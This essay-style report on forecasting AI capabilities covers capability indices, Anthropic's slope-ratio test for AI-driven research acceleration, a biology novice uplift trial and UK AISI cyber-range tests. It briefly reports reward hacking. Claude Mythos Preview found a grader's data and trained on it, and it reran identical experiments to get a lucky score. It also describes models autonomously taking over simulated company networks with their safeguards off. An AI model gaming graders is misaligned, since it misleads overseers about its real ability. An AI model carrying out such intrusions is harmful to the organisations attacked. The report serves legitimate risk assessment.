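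Psychologists estimate traits with latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these to AI, they leave out the AI model's size, and Kearns found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for it. The main component in observational scaling laws was also largely a proxy for size. Observational scaling laws also ignore measurement error, so they fit the quirks of the benchmarks in the sample. In Kearns's alternative, size influences several separate capabilities, which then produce the scores with some error. On public leaderboard results, it predicted scores on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

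The problem the thesis identifies matters more for new generations of models than for new tasks, though the thesis tested only new tasks. A relation that works because large models are good at everything will mislead forecasters once developers can improve one skill without making the model bigger. Climate constraints based on tropical clouds had a similar problem with the CMIP6 models, whose higher climate sensitivity came partly from the Southern Ocean.

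### One score per model

A forecaster who wants to follow progress over years needs a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, since the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory. Exam boards use the same statistics to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index of this type:

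p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the known results. Results on only some of the tests are enough to estimate a model's θ, though with wider error bars.

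For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. At abilities of 4 and 5, the chances are 98.2% and 99.3%. The same step in ability raises the chance by 23 percentage points in the middle and by about one percentage point near the top. Easy benchmarks therefore contain almost no information about how strong the strongest models are.

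Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The choice of those two numbers doesn't affect comparisons between rates of progress, because stretching a scale evenly leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged. Unlike degrees of warming, however, the scale depends on the choice of an S-shaped formula. A formula with a different shape could spread out the upper end of the scale and make the same test results look like faster progress.

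### Eight curves for the same history

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether progress since 2023 had sped up. It used four measures: an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML (a set of machine-learning problems), ECI, and the logarithm of the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long people need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

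The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a second for the rest. To choose between the curves, they fitted each one to the early data, predicted the next six months of results, added one more observation and repeated the process. They then removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves was stable. Testing predictions is a much better way to choose a curve than measuring how closely it passes to all the points, since a flexible curve can always be made to pass close to them.

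Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two-line version did best on those three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend about two to three times as steep afterwards. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models to work that way. It also had only about a year of data before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works well. Epoch AI warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

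The best curve also benefits from hindsight. Epoch's earliest forecasts of ECI used data up to June 2024, before there were any reasoning models to fit a line to. Anyone extrapolating then would have missed the jump, however carefully they had tested the old trend.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. Six months is too short to tell them apart. If progress started at 15 points a year and that rate rose by 5 points every year, the index would be only 0.6 points above a straight-line forecast after six months, well within ordinary error. After three years it would be 22.5 points above, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

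### Anthropic's test for a bend

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, singles out AI that automates AI research, because each generation of models could then speed up the next. When the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the policy named two ways to reach the threshold for this capability. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation could dramatically accelerate progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Faster progress from hiring or extra computers would not count.

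Anthropic had previously taken reassurance from its models' failure on a set of research tasks, but it could no longer do so with Mythos Preview. On one task, the model made code run 399 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. The model also cheated on two tasks in ways Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. In one case, it found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting program on them. Anthropic discarded those runs.

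The system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of a model, introduced a trend test in addition to these tasks. The company built its own version of ECI, called AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted the Claude models that had set a new high, chose one of them as a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The later slope divided by the earlier one is the slope ratio, and a ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, lists the slopes for the three breakpoints that Anthropic tried:

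| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Opus 4.6 came just before Mythos Preview on the trend, so the later slope depends on two scores and the time between them. If the gap were two months, an error of 3 points in one score would change the slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the earlier slope. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore nearly worthless as an estimate of a lasting rate. The other two ratios are more believable, but they also depend on only a few models.

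Anthropic acknowledged most of these problems. Few benchmarks were difficult enough for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. The company was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It reran the fit with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also repeated the calculation as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot.

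The error bars are probably still too narrow. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as the error bars. For a simple average, this procedure gives only half the usual standard error, because any two selections share most of their benchmarks. It also cannot reveal an ability that all the benchmarks leave out.

Anthropic later compared Mythos Preview and the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 with the old trend, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend, within the error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The result for Opus 4.7 suggests that the gains had not spread to every new Claude model. The slope ratio leaves out Opus 4.7 because the test counts only models that set a new high.

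### What caused the bend

A steeper trend line doesn't show what caused the change. Anthropic interviewed the researchers who worked on the advances behind Mythos Preview, and they said that the AI models of the time had given them little help. Anthropic concluded that people had made the advances. The interviews are the most direct evidence in the assessment, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic did not say publicly what the advances were, though it gave external reviewers more detail.

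The timing also weakened the case against Mythos Preview, because its score reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. Anthropic could not yet observe how much Mythos Preview would speed up the development of its successors. This is a fair defence of the model, but it means the slope test gives a warning only after the models responsible have been in use for some time.

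Anthropic staff typically estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic thought this would less than double the pace of progress, since researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. Staff had also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

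Anthropic based its decision more on its everyday experience of the model than on any of this evidence. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The official responsible for the scaling policy made that judgement after talking to employees and watching how they worked. The system card illustrates it with several failures. In one, a user repeatedly asked the model to check the facts in a tutorial but kept finding errors. In another, after finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

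The formal evidence on this point was thin. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026), reviewing the risk report that Anthropic had published in February, criticized a similar survey for its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. An external test of Mythos Preview pointed to greater ability. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. However, the project had a clear measure of success and quick feedback, which much research lacks.

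Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The index had little influence on that decision. Anthropic had introduced it to rule out acceleration, but it showed acceleration, so Anthropic based the decision on interviews and expert judgement.

### From April to November

The next two assessments were less alarming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, placed the model on the expected trendline and well below the company's engineers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with both conclusions. But being on trend is less reassuring once the trend has steepened, because a model can match the new trend even if progress is twice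 as fast as before.

METR then examined Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, whereas a chart of the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

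The finding about AI's share is hard to evaluate from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

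Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Progress comes from growing compute as well as better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate rises to ten times after several months at the faster pace, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

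Anthropic's estimate in April implied a figure closer to 40, ten times the productivity gain of four that its staff reported. If we assume that progress rises as a fixed power of the productivity gain, the two figures lead to different conclusions from the same reports:

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress with a gain of 4 times | Progress with a gain of 12 times |
|---|---|---|
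| About 40 times (Anthropic, April) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| About 10 times (Cotra, November) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

The right-hand column uses a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra says Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by November. That gain less than doubles progress on the April conversion but slightly more than doubles it on Cotra's. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 can't distinguish between them. The disputed conversion between researchers' output and progress therefore matters about as much as the tripling of the reported gain.

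The threshold had also changed. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible explanation. In early November, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it had already met it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers on the subject in its latest system card.

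The next step will probably be harder to measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Google DeepMind's steadier index

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the evidence included the company's internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

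Both developers had a model above the trend line and attributed this to something other than AI. Google's explanation would be easier to test than Anthropic's, because a company can add up its compute but has to rely on people's accounts of where their ideas came from. The two indices are not comparable, so the choice of benchmarks could partly explain why one line is steady and the other bends.

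A steady trend is also limited evidence that AI is not speeding up progress. Anthropic argued in April that AI cannot be speeding up progress if the overall rate has not risen, but this holds only if everything else stays the same. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, and a constant rate could mask a growing contribution from AI.

### How far the resemblance to emergent constraints goes

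An observational scaling law has nearly the same structure as an emergent constraint. Both relate, across a set of models, something easy to observe to something not yet available. A trend in a capability index resembles an emergent constraint less closely, because its predictor is the date.

| | Emergent constraint | Observational scaling law | Capability-index trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the points are | Climate models | AI models from many developers | The best AI models over time |
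| Predictor | A property of today's climate | Scores on easier benchmarks | Release date |
| Target | The future of the real climate | A stronger model's score on a harder task | A later model's index score |
| Reason to expect the relation | Physics, in the best cases | Shared skills that grow with compute | Steady growth in compute, staff and ideas |
| Time until someone can check | Decades | Until someone runs the test | Months |

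Climate models simulate the Earth, and a whole ensemble can share the same error. AI models such as GPT-4 are themselves the systems being studied, so the regression of Ruan and colleagues has no such gap between the ensemble and reality. It does have a gap between the benchmarks and the work that people care about. Nearly all benchmarks use well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check, while Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview weakest at long, ambiguous projects and at judging the quality of its own work. If every benchmark leaves out the same ability, adding more of them won't help, just as adding climate models doesn't help when they all lack the same cloud process.

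The laws of physics will also be the same in 2090, whereas AI developers change their methods on purpose and can train towards the benchmarks that forecasters use. A trend that held for years can break when a company finds a better method, as happened with reasoning models. Forecasters can't detect such a change from the date alone, but they might from scores on easier tasks, because researchers can measure those on the new model itself.

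Separating causes is a problem in both fields. The constraint on the transient climate response works best after the 1970s, when greenhouse gases dominated the change in forcing and researchers had independent estimates of the rest. Anthropic published no comparable estimates of how much AI progress came from compute, new staff, human ideas and AI assistance. Its slope ratio measured the combined effect of all four, but its threshold concerned only AI assistance.

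The great advantage of the AI forecasts is that they can be checked soon. Epoch AI could test eight curves against the following six months many times, while nobody can yet compare an emergent constraint with the climate of 2090. But these checks only show how well the curves predict index scores, not what causes the scores to change. By November 2026, there was little doubt that Anthropic's trend had steepened, but the main evidence on how much of the change was due to AI was still secret.

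## AI biology and cyber risk: capability trends beside direct tests

In biology and cybersecurity, researchers have directly tested what models, or the people using them, can do outside the benchmarks. Novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI, and AI models tried to break into simulated company networks. The biology benchmarks made AI look more useful to novices than it turned out to be, whereas in cybersecurity the models soon exceeded the published trend.

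### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By mid-2025, leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Biosecurity researchers worried that such models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician outside the team randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

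Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

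The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (about 1.02–1.60) |
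| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The intervals for growing cells are approximate and were calculated here from the number of successes in each group. Growing cells was the only task on which AI made a statistically significant difference, and then only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model combining all five tasks, which Hong and colleagues added because so few people had finished. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

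### How far the trial contradicts the benchmarks

A benchmark score isn't an estimate of how many novices will succeed in a laboratory, so the best guide to what people expected is a set of forecasts from a companion study. Biology experts and people with a strong forecasting record predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. At that rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but four did. Part of the error had nothing to do with AI, since the internet group also did about half as well as predicted.

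The forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The interval for the main outcome extends to 2.62, so it doesn't rule out an effect that large, but the pooled estimate for the core tasks makes one unlikely. If we treat the logarithm of the pooled ratio as normally distributed, the chance that the true ratio is 2.25 or more is about 3%. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI helped less than people expected, but poor evidence that it didn't help at all, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

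Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the benefit to novices because experts write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. The trial may have understated what a more skilled user could get from the same models, since about 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

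The trial also can't show how usefulness changes as benchmark scores rise. The researchers chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks and let participants switch between them. The trial therefore gives only one data point, and an emergent constraint would need results from a range of models, including weak ones.

Models are now much stronger than the ones the participants used. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in black-hole physics and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

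### Anthropic's biology threshold in November 2026

For chemical and biological risk, Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The novice trial provides little evidence for or against that judgment, because inventing a weapon would take expertise that its participants lacked.

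Anthropic's evidence included an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, worked with the model on difficult scientific problems. As Mowshowitz reports from the system card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they had needed the model to finish in the 16 hours allowed. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

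The figures for time saved are people's guesses about what would have happened without AI. The laboratory trial is a reason to distrust such guesses. Over the weeks, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced that they helped.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as crossing it. Each new model does slightly better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump. The doubt is reasonable, because the estimate of working days saved nearly doubled between two models without any report becoming feasible. If poor judgement is now holding the teams back, danger could rise quickly once someone finds a way around it, with little warning from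 the earlier scores.

### Tests on simulated company networks

AI capability in cybersecurity has already jumped suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can attack a simulated computer network without human help. It began with published hacking puzzles, but Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and rarely included monitoring by defenders, so the institute started building its own networks, called cyber ranges.

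One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small and poorly defended company. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other network at the time (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to TechInformed, AISI and its US counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer released for anyone to download after the test.

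| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| Summer | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
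| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the apparent doubling between April and May could be luck.

The December result is too large to attribute to chance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it completed. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, chance alone would give it all three failures and GPT-6 Astra all eleven successes about once in 364 cases. The count leaves out any runs that GPT-6 Astra didn't complete. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

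The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

### The conditions of the December test

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the public can do with these models, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions, most of which made the test easier than a real attack:

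- Automated security software protected the network, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.
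- The models had one narrow goal.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. At a real company, security staff would have had 15 to 43 hours to notice a typical attack. Another evaluator's results suggest this would have mattered. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or the configuration mistake may have helped more than AISI realised.

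On the other hand, AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could have improved the results.

### The trend that the models outran

AISI also tests models on a set of narrower hacking tasks and measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that they can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. These rates imply growth over a year by factors of 2.8 and 5.9, so the revision roughly doubled the task length forecast for a year ahead.

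AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether this was the start of a new trend or "an isolated break", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI got a similar result from a capability index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

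The trend does not give a date by which a model should have solved Zero Energy, but AISI's staff knew the trend as well as anyone and had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Well-informed people therefore underestimated AI here, whereas they had overestimated it in the biology trial.

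One reason is that the two cybersecurity tests let models use very different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The February trend used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. On The Last Ones, performance had kept improving up to a limit of 100 million tokens. A trend measured with a low limit can therefore miss much of what an attacker could get from the same model by using more tokens.

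Another reason is that small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes 19% of attacks, and at 99%, 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers only illustrate how a small rise in single-task scores, even near their maximum, can greatly increase the share of attacks completed.

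The published results look much like this. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in April Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks but succeeded in only three in ten attempts on the full network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on single challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Between the two OpenAI models that differed so completely on Zero Energy, Irregular's single-task scores rose only from 94% to 100% on network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

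The same arithmetic applied to the novices in the laboratory. More than two thirds of the AI group grew cells successfully, but the number who completed the whole sequence depended on the harder tasks of assembling DNA and producing the virus, so help with growing cells could hardly change that number.

### How independent the tests are

A direct test adds the most evidence to a trend when the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. By that standard, the biology trial is a better check on the biology benchmarks than AISI's networks are on AISI's cyber trend.

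| | Biology benchmarks and the novice trial | AISI's task trend and its networks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The trial used models with high benchmark scores | Mythos Preview took both tests |
| Evaluator | Different | AISI for both |
| Who prompted the models | Researchers for the benchmarks, novices in the trial | AISI for both |
| Tasks | Written questions and physical work | Short and long hacking tasks |
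| Measure of success | Correct answers and laboratory measurements | Completed tasks for both |

Errors in a benchmark's answer key could not affect whether a participant's cells grew in the trial. However, the trial was not entirely separate from the AI industry, because one of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication, but funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

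AISI's tests have more in common with each other. AISI acknowledged that its earlier networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy still had nobody to respond. The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and a SpecterOps brochure (2026) quotes AISI thanking the company for designing the ranges used in AISI's earlier research. If SpecterOps overlooked some feature of realistic attacks, the omission could therefore affect several of the results.

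The software that connects a model to its tools can also distort a comparison. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos broke into a live network. A cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap between the models. An evaluator that uses similar software for both its short tasks and its network tests could underestimate the same models on both, and the two results would wrongly appear to confirm each other.

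Before AISI published its December results, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, but said it could not rule out that level for Astra. Irregular also found a sharp increase between the two models. The three organisations used different tests, so AISI's configuration mistake is unlikely to have created the jump. It is much less certain whether Astra can break into a well-defended company while people are watching, because the test closest to that situation did not include anyone watching.

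## Whether AI risk assessments should discount scaling extrapolations

Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial and underestimated it on AISI's hardest network. These errors are a reason to trust scaling extrapolations less, but they don't show whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. Discounting suits this doubt because it reduces the evidence's influence without changing its central estimate. The WCRP team discounted emergent constraints by leaving most of them out of its main calculation, and the IPCC team by widening their range.

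### A wider forecast is not a later one

Suppose a trend in a capability index puts a dangerous threshold 12 months away, with a standard deviation of 3 months. An assessor decides that the error bars leave out too much and doubles the standard deviation to 6 months. If the date follows a bell curve, the forecast changes like this:

| | Standard deviation 3 months | Standard deviation 6 months |
|---|---|---|
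| Chance of crossing within 6 months | 2% | 16% |
| Chance of crossing within 12 months | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of crossing within 18 months | 98% | 84% |
| Time until the chance of a crossing reaches 5% | 7.1 months | 2.1 months |

Discounting leaves the central date unchanged but makes an early crossing about seven times as likely. (The wider curve also implies a 2% chance that a model has already crossed the threshold. If tests have ruled that out, the 16% chance of an early crossing falls to 14%.) A late crossing also becomes more likely, but early and late errors are rarely equally harmful. A developer that wants a 95% chance of finishing its safeguards in time has seven months under the original forecast and two under the discounted one.

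Discounting widens the forecast, which brings action forward under a precautionary rule and delays it under a rule that requires high confidence. A regulator who acts when the chance of a crossing within six months reaches 10% would act on the discounted forecast but not on the original. A regulator who waits for 90% confidence in a crossing within 18 months would act on the original but not on the discounted forecast.

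Discounting the trend can also move the central date when an assessor combines the trend with other evidence. Suppose experts expect the threshold in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 12. If the assessor weights the trend and the experts' forecast by their precision, the original trend gets 94% of the weight and the combined estimate is 12.7 months. The discounted trend gets 80%, and the combined estimate is 14.4 months. The date moves later only because these experts expect a later one. Even so, the chance of a crossing within six months rises from 1% to 6%.

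A bell curve for the date is a simplification. The time to a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, so speed is in the denominator, as λ is in the formula for climate sensitivity. A developer 15 points below the threshold and gaining 15 points a year reaches it in 12 months. At 20 points a year it takes 9 months, and at 10 points a year it takes 18. Uncertainty about speed therefore extends the late side of the range more than the early side.

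### How far the trend has to stretch

A relation that holds across existing models may fail for models outside their range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaling laws are empirical regularities rather than mathematical guarantees. They have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but could break down at the next. They also predict technical scores rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as scaling laws implied. Particular skills can also appear abruptly while overall performance rises smoothly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew.

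Small disagreements about a trend also become large ones over time. Bengio and colleagues give about 30 minutes as the length of software task that AI agents completed 80% of the time in 2025, with a doubling every seven months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, cites a doubling time of four to seven months for tasks of this kind. Starting from 30 minutes, the two ends of that range give these forecasts:

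| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54 minutes | 85 minutes | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 4 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 5.4 hours | 32 hours | 5.9 |
| 4 years | 58 hours | 2,048 hours | 35 |

After four years, one rate gives tasks of about seven working days and the other gives tasks of a full working year. A single discount for every forecast date would be too large for next spring or too small for 2030.

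Defenders of extrapolation can reply that most safety decisions concern the next model or two. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Larger models take more compute to train, so the fitted range also spans at least six orders of magnitude in compute, and another year extends it by no more than about 12%. This is a good argument for a small discount at short range, as long as developers keep building models the same way. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A new model can therefore be close to earlier ones in training compute and still differ in ways that affect whether the extrapolation holds.

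### Scores that people can choose or train for

AI forecasters can choose their measures, much as climate researchers can choose their predictors. If forecasters require a success rate of 50% instead of 80%, the task length that Bengio and colleagues give rises from about 30 minutes to 2.5 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that fivefold increase takes 16 months. The choice of success rate therefore shifts the date on which AI "can do" week-long projects by more than a year, even if forecasters agree on the trend.

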